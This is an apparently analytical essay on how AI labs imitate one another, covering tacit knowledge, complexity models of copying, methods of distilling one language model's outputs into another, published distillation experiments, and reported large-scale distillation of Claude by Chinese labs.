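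Szulanski did not measure tacit knowledge separately, so his results can't show how much of the difficulty it caused. They suggest that Orrin might struggle even if Halden gave it every document and tried to help. But Szulanski studied units of one company, which have some reason to share what they know. His finding that the source's motivation mattered little therefore does not apply to a rival like Halden, which has strong reason to withhold what it knows.

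### How complexity protects a firm

Suppose Orrin tries to reconstruct Halden's recipe from published papers and gossip, and gets each decision right nine times out of ten. If the errors are independent, the probability of getting ten decisions all right is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. For fifty decisions, it is about 0.5%. Porter (1996), in *What is Strategy*, used the same calculation to argue that rivals will find it hard to match a whole system of activities. He added that copying only part of the system can make a firm worse off, citing Continental Lite, an airline that imitated Southwest with disastrous results.

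This sum is too pessimistic about imitators, because it assumes that a single mistake ruins the copy and that nobody can correct it afterwards. Jan Rivkin's simulations allow for corrections. They belong to a family of models that management researchers adapted from evolutionary biology, in which a firm makes $N$ decisions, each with two options. The payoff from each decision depends on the decision itself and on $K$ of the others. Csaszar and Siggelkow, who use a model of the same type, define the firm's performance as the average of these payoffs:

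$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the payoff from decision $i$, given how the firm has made the $K$ decisions that affect it. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every possible combination. If $K = 0$, the decisions are independent and the firm can settle them one at a time. If $K = N - 1$, changing any decision alters the payoff from all the others.

Interactions between choices make it hard to improve step by step. For example, someone training a model might choose whether to make large adjustments to the weights and whether to process examples in large batches. The numbers below are invented, with $N = 2$ and $K = 1$.

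| Large adjustments? | Large batches? | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Performance $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

A lab that uses neither option scores 0.60. Changing either decision alone makes its model worse, so a lab that tries one change at a time will stay at 0.60 and never reach 0.90. Researchers call such a position a local peak. As $K$ rises, there are more local peaks where a firm can get stuck.

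In *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000), Rivkin showed that copying errors hurt an imitator more as complexity increases. The same kind of model explains why, in *Reproducing Knowledge*, the original firm's advantage over imitators was greatest at moderate complexity. The original firm and its imitators both start from an imperfect copy of the original success, but the original firm makes fewer mistakes because it is better informed.

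When decisions hardly interact, mistakes do little lasting harm because either firm can find and fix them one by one. Csaszar and Siggelkow found this when they simulated firms with 12 decisions, each affected by two others. Copying more of a successful firm's decisions helped in the short run, but copying more than eight brought little further benefit because the imitator could rediscover the rest. When almost every decision affects every other, even the original firm's few mistakes can leave it near the wrong peak, so both firms fail. At intermediate levels of interaction, the original firm makes few enough mistakes to recover its original success, but its rival makes too many and gets stuck with a worse set of decisions.

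A variation on the opening sum produces the same pattern without a simulation. Suppose the original firm gets each decision right 95% of the time and the imitator 80%, and that $m$ decisions interact so closely that all of them must be right. The original firm's chance of success then exceeds the imitator's by $0.95^m - 0.80^m$. With one decision, the gap is 15 percentage points. With ten, the chances of success are 60% and 11%, and the gap grows to 49 points. With fifty, the original firm succeeds only 8% of the time and the imitator almost never, so the gap shrinks to 8 points.

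None of this requires tacit knowledge. Every decision in the model is a choice between two options, and a firm could list all of its choices on a page. Complexity determines how much damage a mistake does, but it does not explain why the imitator makes more mistakes than the original firm. The imitator may make more because the original firm keeps secrets, because its staff can't describe some of what they do, or both. An imitator who sees the whole list makes no mistakes, so complexity offers no protection, since $1^N = 1$ for any $N$.

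An imitator may also gain a lot without copying everything. In Csaszar and Siggelkow's simulations with few interactions between practices, a firm that copied just one or two practices whenever it got stuck did much better in the long run. The borrowed practices moved the firm off its local peak, so it could search for a better one. Orrin might likewise benefit from a few fragments of Halden's recipe, since it wants a good model and not necessarily Halden-4. But some of Halden's choices may suit only Halden's data and machines. Csaszar and Siggelkow allow for this by letting the value of a practice vary between firms.

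### Three cases from an AI lab

One way to identify a barrier is to ask what Orrin would need to overcome it. That might be a document, time with the people who have the skill, or a physical thing.

The learning-rate schedule for Halden-4 is secret without being tacit. The learning rate sets how large the adjustments to the weights are, and the schedule specifies how it changes during training. Halden may have spent heavily on experiments to find a good schedule and may guard it closely, but the schedule is only a short formula or a few lines of code, and an engineer at Orrin who saw it could use it the same day. It may still work badly at Orrin if it depends on the size of Halden's batches, but that is a problem of complexity, and Orrin could solve it by stealing the batch settings too. Halden's reasons for choosing the schedule may be tacit, if nobody there could fully explain them.

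Suppose, by contrast, that the error that training is meant to reduce suddenly jumps halfway through a run. An experienced engineer has to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier saved copy of the weights, or stop and look for a fault. If the engineer usually chooses well but can explain only roughly why, this judgment is tacit knowledge. Orrin could steal the charts from every run Halden has made and still not know which small irregularities the engineer ignores. It would probably need to hire the engineer or gain a lot of the same experience, much as the Glasgow physicists needed to work beside their Russian visitor.

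The engineer's judgement does not have to stay tacit. Much of it may be relational in Collins's sense, and a colleague who asked the right questions during a few bad runs could turn some of the answers into written rules or automatic alarms. Another part may be collective, such as a team's shared idea of how much trouble is normal in a large run. That would be harder to write down or for one departing engineer to take with them.

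A cluster of chips is a barrier to copying because it is scarce, not because rivals lack knowledge. Orrin may know exactly which chips Halden uses, how many there are and how they are connected, and still have to wait years for the money, electricity and chips. The cluster is a complementary asset when Halden uses it to serve customers, and it also helps Halden train the next model. Sidney Winter, quoted by Sharapov and MacAulay, wrote in 1987 that nobody can walk out of a steel plant with its economic value in a pocket, although someone leaving a research laboratory might. Nobody could do so with a data centre either, but an employee could leave with the learning-rate schedule written on a scrap of paper.

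Chips and know-how are easy to confuse because a lab needs both. Keeping thousands of chips working together takes skill, some of which may be tacit, so Orrin could buy a cluster identical to Halden's and get less out of it. Buying more chips might make up the difference, but Orrin's engineers would still have to learn how to run them.

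## What training on another model's outputs transfers

Distillation avoids several of these barriers because Orrin needs none of Halden's code, documents or staff. How much Orrin's student model learns depends partly on whether Orrin can see the probabilities that Halden-4 calculates or only its text output, and partly on whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. Engineers use three main methods, and an ordinary customer account is normally enough for only one of them.

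### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Developers first used distillation to shrink their own models. Averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy, but running them all for every user takes too much computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and trained one small model to imitate a large model or a group of models. They thought people were too quick to equate a model's knowledge with its weights. If the knowledge is instead a mapping from inputs to outputs, another model with entirely different weights can learn it.

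Much of what a model has learned lies in the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers, which are missing from a label that gives only the right answer. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of an image classifier that may assign a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a chance still many times larger than that of being a carrot.

For each possible answer $i$, the network calculates a score $z_i$, called a logit. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

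$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so small ones have more influence on training. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three words can follow. The logits below are invented.

| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher at $T=1$ | Teacher at $T=3$ | Student's logit | Student at $T=3$ |
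|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 3 | 42.2% |
| Sydney | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 3 | 42.2% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0 | 15.5% |

Training reduces the cross-entropy $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, where $p$ is the teacher's set of probabilities and $q$ the student's. Here it is 0.95 at $T=3$. Its lowest possible value, reached when the student matches the teacher exactly, is 0.83 rather than zero because the teacher's probability is spread over several answers. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each of the student's logits is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, which is −0.081 for Canberra, +0.059 for Sydney and +0.022 for Melbourne. A training step therefore raises Canberra's logit and lowers the other two, Sydney's more than Melbourne's.

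When the developer also knows the correct answer, the full loss has two parts:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

The superscripts show the temperature, $y$ gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The slopes from the first part shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the balance steady when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the second part.

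"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 after ordinary training. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, the student's training images included no 3s. After a correction for its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The size of the correction was chosen using the test images, which inflates the figure, but the student had still learned to recognise 3s without seeing one. It could learn this because the teacher gave a higher probability of "3" to the 2s and 8s that looked a little like one.

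With a language model, the same calculation happens at every token. Orrin can't do it with Halden-4, because Halden's API doesn't return the probabilities. Orrin could estimate them for one position by asking the same question a thousand times and counting the replies, which would include about 47 of "Sydney" and two of "Melbourne". But a long reply has thousands of positions, and Orrin would have to do this at each one.

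### Training on written answers

Orrin's easiest option is to collect finished replies and train the student to predict them token by token, as in supervised fine-tuning. At each position, the student learns only which token the teacher's reply contained. In the example, it would learn "Canberra" and nothing about the other two cities.

This method has a second weakness, which *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) describes as a mismatch between training and use. During training, the student predicts each token after text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, it must continue from a point that the teacher's proofs seldom contain, and it has had little practice at recovering.

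### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by having the student write the text. The teacher then calculates how probable each of the student's tokens was. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, a study from the electronics company Xiaomi and Peking University, give each token $y_t$ the score

$$A_t = \ln p(y_t) - \ln q(y_t)$$

where $p$ is again the teacher's probability and $q$ the student's. At a temperature of 1, the student in the example gives Canberra and Sydney 48.8% each. If it writes "Sydney", the score is $\ln(0.047/0.488)$, or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. If it writes "Canberra", the score is about +0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually produces one score for a whole attempt, so a student that fails a long task gets little indication of where it went wrong. Here it gets a score for every token.

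The teacher has to evaluate text that it did not write, which a chat service does not normally offer. But it returns little information. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model that learned from seven specialist teachers, describes taking only one number from a teacher for each token. Some researchers are working on "black-box" versions that do not depend on the teacher's probabilities, and *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) cites one. A rival could also ask a closed model to grade its student's attempts in words, which needs no special access but gives a much coarser signal.

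*Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) points out that on-policy distillation also requires a student that already performs adequately. If none of the student's attempts come near a solution, the teacher has little worth scoring.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the student learns from | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | A probability for every possible token | More than ordinary |
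| Written answers | Teacher | The tokens of the reply | Ordinary |
| On-policy distillation | Student | A score for each of its own tokens | Usually more than ordinary |

### Experiments before 2025

The models in the two earliest experiments are all obsolete, but the experiments set the terms of the debate. In early 2023, several teams fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that these models had almost caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim on student models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. For broad imitation, they gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and replies that people had already made public. For narrow imitation, they had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions test.

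The broad imitators looked impressive. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best one's replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the raters were mostly responding to style. When a ChatGPT reply contained a list, the student's reply to the same request contained one 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. Its accuracy on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving did not improve, and sometimes fell. The scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT got 31, were as follows:

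| Student | Before training | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed almost two thirds of the larger student model's gap to ChatGPT, while broad imitation widened it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a rival would do better to build a stronger base model than to imitate, and that imitation poses little threat to a firm whose base model is far ahead. Their title, "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", fits their experiments, which used weak students and at most 150 million tokens, but it is too sweeping for distillation in general. They acknowledged that more advanced data collection methods might work better.

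By late 2024 the model to copy was OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on tens of thousands of solutions from an o1 model. They had first fine-tuned it on detailed step-by-step solutions to prepare it to write at length. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems in that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, while o1-preview, the early version of o1, solved 12.

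Huang and colleagues presented this as overtaking o1-preview, but a difference of one problem out of 30 could easily be luck. The comparison was also with the wrong model because, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) objected, the teacher was o1-mini, which solved 21. Huang and colleagues also did not compare the student's score with the base model's score before distillation, so it is hard to tell how much the o1 solutions contributed.

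In a side experiment in the same study, fine-tuning transferred a way of working through problems to new subjects, but not factual knowledge. The team fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model on about 10,000 of the mathematical solutions, half of them translated into Chinese. Experts' ratings of its answers to planning questions then rose from 82 to 88 on one set and from 77 to 87 on another. But its score on one Chinese test of factual accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, partly because the model had begun to imitate the use of a search engine and invent the results.

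### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose replies included its reasoning. R1 is now well behind the frontier, but DeepSeek also trained students of several sizes on the same data, which shows the effect of size. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the students were existing open-weight models, mostly from the Qwen family, trained on 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had generated with R1. Epoch AI estimates that these samples contain about 4 billion tokens, some 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. Epoch also says the students were trained to match R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek describes only supervised fine-tuning on text samples, which anyone who could read R1's replies could have done.

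The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, mostly easier than those in AIME. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
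| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The 32-billion student kept most of R1's ability on all three tests. The smallest student scored 84% on MATH-500, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 75%, but only nine points above chance on GPQA. Someone who looked only at MATH-500 would think that R1's ability fitted into a model this small.

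DeepSeek then tested whether a student could learn as much without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for over 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. That model reached 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled student of the same size, and scored lower on the other tests too. So training on R1's written answers improved a model of this size more than extensive reinforcement learning did. Just as important for Orrin, DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, which is how R1 itself got its reasoning ability.

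### OpenThoughts and Olmo 3

DeepSeek released its student models but not the 800,000 samples used to train them, and outside researchers set out to learn how to make such a dataset. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter. In most of them, they varied one step in making the dataset, generated 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and compared the results.

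Some of the findings run against common sense. Discarding the teacher's wrong answers made no significant difference, whichever of many methods was used. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times and keeping all the answers helped a good deal. Questions from one or two excellent sources worked better than a wide mixture. A student trained with the best of these choices on 1.2 million examples scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, while DeepSeek's own distilled student of the same size scored 38%. The two started from different versions of Qwen, so the data may not explain the whole gap. But the first student had a weaker teacher than DeepSeek's R1 and still did better, which suggests that a lot depends on how people use a teacher.

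Olmo 3 is a language model whose developers published their training data as well as the weights, and its recipe drew on OpenThoughts. According to Interconnects, a newsletter whose author worked on the model, Olmo 3's set of worked examples contains 20 billion tokens, about five times as many as DeepSeek's. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats this sixfold reduction as the most that distillation could have contributed, because other parts of the recipe also helped.

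### Distillation inside a lab

The newest work uses on-policy distillation from several teachers at once to solve a problem that labs face with their own models. Reinforcement learning in one subject tends to interfere with skills in another. A lab can instead train a separate specialist for each subject and then combine them. The K2 Team merged its specialists' weights. When Ma and colleagues took a simple average of their specialists' weights, the combined model kept only a third of the specialists' gains, but a more careful merging method kept 86%.

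In their alternative, each specialist scores the student's attempts in its own subject. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with specialists in mathematics, instruction following, and software engineering. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the starting student and the specialists each method closed, averaged over the three subjects. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

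| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 45.4 | 54.5 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist teachers | 54.8 | 63.7 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Student after training on written answers | 51.6 | 63.4 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 50.4 | 94% |

The two methods performed similarly in mathematics. They differed most in software engineering, where training on the teacher's written answers closed 65% of the gap and on-policy distillation closed 95%. Software tasks ran to as many as 50 rounds of action and response, which gave the student more chances to reach situations its teacher never encountered. This may be why training on its own attempts helped more there.

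Xiaomi used the same method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights, and the combined model equalled or slightly beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. Xiaomi had full access to every teacher and had made all of them from the same starting model as the student. Orrin has neither advantage with Halden-4, so it cannot easily reproduce these results.

### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

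Ma and colleagues also tried replacing their mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen model that was better at mathematics. The student's average over the two AIME tests fell to 48.6%, slightly below where it had started and about ten points below what it had reached with the smaller specialist. With a variant of the method that used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, the student ended up solving fewer than 1% of the problems.

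The probable cause is that the larger teacher's writing differed too much from the student's. The specialist was derived from the student, so their predictions agreed on most tokens from the start. The larger teacher's probabilities were about five times further from the student's than the specialist's were, by the measure that the training minimises. It therefore gave low scores to much of what the student wrote, and the student learned what to avoid but little about what to do instead.

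Similar surprises occur with written answers. Guha and colleagues found that students trained on answers from QwQ-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, scored 1.9 points higher in code and 2.6 points higher in mathematics than students trained on answers from R1, although R1 itself outscores QwQ-32B on the same benchmarks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on models that operate a computer, also found that the model with the highest benchmark scores is not necessarily the best teacher. According to Interconnects, researchers have often seen a particular teacher's answers make a student worse, for reasons nobody predicted.

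These studies show the pattern more clearly than they explain it. One explanation, which Gudibande and colleagues take from earlier researchers, is that when a teacher's answer relies on something the student never learned in pretraining, the student cannot learn to recall it and learns to guess confidently instead. Something similar could happen with reasoning. A very strong model may skip steps that a weaker one needs to see, so a solution that spells them out would teach the weaker model more. That would fit QwQ's success, but none of the experiments tests it directly.

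This both helps and hurts a lab that wants to protect itself. Halden can close Orrin's account, and Orrin may find that a cheaper open-weight model teaches its student just as well. But Orrin can't tell in advance which teacher will suit its student, so it has to run experiments, much as Guha and colleagues did, and a newcomer would have to run more.

### What limits the transfer

The student's size is one limit on what distillation transfers, as DeepSeek's results show. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. It also notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models tend to do worse on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge. This limit is not serious for a company with plenty of chips, because it can train a student as large as the teacher. But a large student still costs money to run, and distilled models that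 are cheap to use have often lost some of the teacher's abilities.

Coverage of many kinds of task is harder to obtain, because a student trained on written answers learns mainly about the kinds of request it has seen answered. This is why narrow imitation worked in 2023 and broad imitation did not. Raoof and colleagues measured how much the choice of tasks matters by comparing 95 ways of producing them, each time training the same 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 examples from the same teacher. On a set of 100 software faults, the student's score ranged from zero with the worst source to 32% with the best. The best source also depended on the skill being tested. Synthetic programming tasks helped most with software faults, and questions from a forum for computer users helped most with operating a computer by typed commands.

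A rival with unlimited access to a model still has to know what to ask. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part. Anyone can store prompts in a file, so they are not tacit knowledge, but a sense of which ones will be worth answering may be. The student that recognised a 3 without having seen one learned from its teacher's probabilities, which contained information about cases nobody had asked about. Orrin has only written answers, which contain far less of that information.

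Labs can deliberately impose a third limit by hiding a model's reasoning text. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and o1-mini wrote almost 10,000 tokens on average to find one. If Orrin were trained only on the final numbers, it would learn nothing more than it could from the published answer key. DeepSeek observes that even written solutions by people often omit the moments when the solver checks a step or changes course, and that a student needs to see these to learn to do the same.

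OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden from the start. Google showed the reasoning of its Gemini models for a time and then stopped, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Lambert thinks that answers without reasoning text would be very hard to train on. This is a practitioner's judgement, and the experiments support it only indirectly. The Shanghai student of o1-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, solved 43% of AIME problems, while its teacher solved 70%. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student, a fifth the size of the Shanghai one, came much closer to its teacher, R1, which shows its reasoning. But DeepSeek also used many more examples and a different student model, so the difference can't be attributed to hidden reasoning alone.

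Hiding a model's reasoning text is a form of secrecy, like withholding probabilities, and how well it protects a lab depends on what the most open lab reveals. Guha and colleagues write that the visible reasoning of Gemini, QwQ and R1 made it possible to train small models on long reasoning. Once an open-weight model with visible reasoning is good enough in a subject, Orrin can learn the general way of working from that model and use Halden-4 only for what the open model cannot do.

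Finally, distillation does not replace reinforcement learning, in which the student learns by trial and error. Orrin has to run its own student on its own chips to generate the attempts. Interconnects points out that this takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text cannot replace it. Orrin also needs tasks with reliable automatic checks and software environments where the student can practise. In Lambert's view, a first round of worked examples from a strong teacher only starts a long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to matter less as that later work grows.

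In DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion weights, the distilled student easily beat the one trained by reinforcement learning alone. This need not contradict him, because DeepSeek says that adding reinforcement learning to its distilled students could have improved them substantially, and that it left this out only to isolate the effect of distillation. Raoof and colleagues did add it to a student with 8 billion weights and got a better model than with worked examples alone. Distillation and reinforcement learning therefore seem to build on each other. A company that can only distill can copy a good deal in familiar subjects, but it then can't improve further until it has a better teacher.

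### Whether outputs carry the capability

The argument that copying gets around the need for tacit knowledge assumes that a model's outputs or weights carry its capability. If "capability" means what a model does, this is partly true of outputs. A student model of reasonable size can learn most of a teacher's skill in a subject that the prompts cover well. It learns much less of the teacher's general knowledge, and nobody has shown that training on written answers alone can reproduce everything a frontier model does.

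Distillation does not appear to be hindered when the teacher model's knowledge is tacit. DeepSeek trained R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with no worked examples, and reports that habits such as checking its own work seemed to emerge during training. Nobody had written rules for these habits, yet DeepSeek passed such habits on to its small student models through samples of text, without having to describe them. The builders of TEA lasers also learned things that their hosts could not have listed, but they had to visit a working laboratory, and their hosts could refuse. A customer of Halden can have Halden-4 demonstrate a skill a million times, and the student picks up the regularities whether or not anyone at Halden or Orrin could put them into words. This breaks with the pattern that Kogut and Zander described, in which knowledge that people cannot codify transfers slowly.

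The result is different for the second meaning of "capability", what a firm can make. DeepSeek's report describes two ideas that the team could not get to work well. One was to reward the model for each correct step of its reasoning, and the other was a search method that had helped computers play Go. Both had looked promising, and the team spent time and computing power finding out that they didn't work well. All 800,000 of R1's samples contain no trace of either, and outsiders know about these failures only because DeepSeek published them. The samples also don't show how DeepSeek designed its rewards or kept training stable. Gudibande and colleagues made the same point about ChatGPT in 2023, writing that imitation gives no direct way to improve on the original developer's design decisions.

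Huang and colleagues, who had just benefited from distillation themselves, went further and warned that researchers who rely on it do not get practice building search and reasoning methods from scratch. These researchers, they wrote, may become unable to catch up with those who invent the methods. Huang and colleagues offer no measurements, and they underrate what imitators learn. A team that has run 1,000 experiments on teachers and prompts has learned things about training, some of which will help it build its own models. But it has learned how to train a student, which is only part of knowing how to make a new teacher.

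Later work has shown that a student can outperform its teacher, which both of these early studies held to be impossible. MiMo-V2-Flash slightly beat several of its specialist teachers. For its successor, MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi combined the teachers' scores with a reward for correct results. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), this frees the student from the limits of any single teacher. Orrin's student could surpass Halden-4 in the same way, but the improvement beyond Halden-4 would come from Orrin's own tasks, rewards and engineers.

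## How much distillation explains rivals' catching up

Experiments with student models show that training on another model's outputs can work, but not that any particular company caught up this way. During 2026 Anthropic accused four Chinese labs of distilling Claude on a large scale, while the best Chinese models stayed within months of the best American ones. A US official considers distillation the main cause of China's progress, but several people who train models or know the Chinese labs well disagree.

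### What Anthropic alleged

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, in a letter to two US senators, it accused Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters described the letter in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026).

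The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the volume of text, based on 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Nathan Lambert uses in Interconnects.

| Lab | Exchanges | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | 34–85 |
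| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks | 130–325 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Not reported | 290–720 |

Some distillation went beyond collecting answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria to supply scores for reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Both labs apparently wanted the reasoning text that American labs hide.

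Anthropic says it traced each of the three February campaigns to a lab with high confidence, and in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers. Its post describes the evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The MiniMax case is the most informative, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it evidently thought a newer teacher was worth having.

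Anthropic's February post includes no replies from the three labs, and Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against cases of intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe researchers who use American models to write answers and code, companies that sell software to automate the process, and specialist workers who prepare the results for training. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to teams short of chips because they can pay for a difficult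 answer once and use it many times.

The review is good evidence that distillation is common in China, but weaker evidence about how the best Chinese models got so good. Most of its examples concern small models, and some of the teacher models were old. In a paper from February 2026, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents. By then GPT-4o was about 19 ECI points behind Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, so the researchers weren't using GPT-4o to get access to frontier capabilities.

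### How much text this is

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, counting only 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. The alleged volume is large for post-training, at 25 times the roughly 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its small student models on R1's answers and five times Olmo 3's set of worked examples. But it is less than 1% of the 15.1 trillion tokens that the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model.

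Lambert agrees that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He adds that quantity is a crude measure, since a lab has to work out how to fit another model's answers into its own training. Developers also use many tokens to have a model clean and rewrite data they already have, so the amount of text used in training may be much smaller than the amount they request.

Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next flagship model and guesses that a small team made them without the rest of the lab knowing. By the estimate in the table, those exchanges could contain almost as much text as DeepSeek used to train its small student models, whose reasoning scores rose sharply. Lambert could still be right, because a few billion tokens can teach a weak model to reason at length, which DeepSeek's flagship could already do.

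### The gap since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 on the ECI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored about 160. DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind when it released R1 in January 2025, according to *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*. The table compares some of the strongest open-weight models since then with a leading closed model available on the day each came out. Most of the scores are from Epoch AI.

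| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Leading closed model | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 142.2 | o3 | 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (update) | July 2025 | 145.8 | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
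| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 4.5 |

The gap goes up and down without a clear trend, and the scores are too uncertain to read much into the changes. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148 to 159. The table also makes the open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are, because it measures the gap on the day of release, when it is smallest. By March 2026 Kimi K2.5 was 9.5 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, and the gap shrank again only when K2.6 appeared. This is why Epoch's average gap for the first months of 2026 is larger, at 8 points, or about four months.

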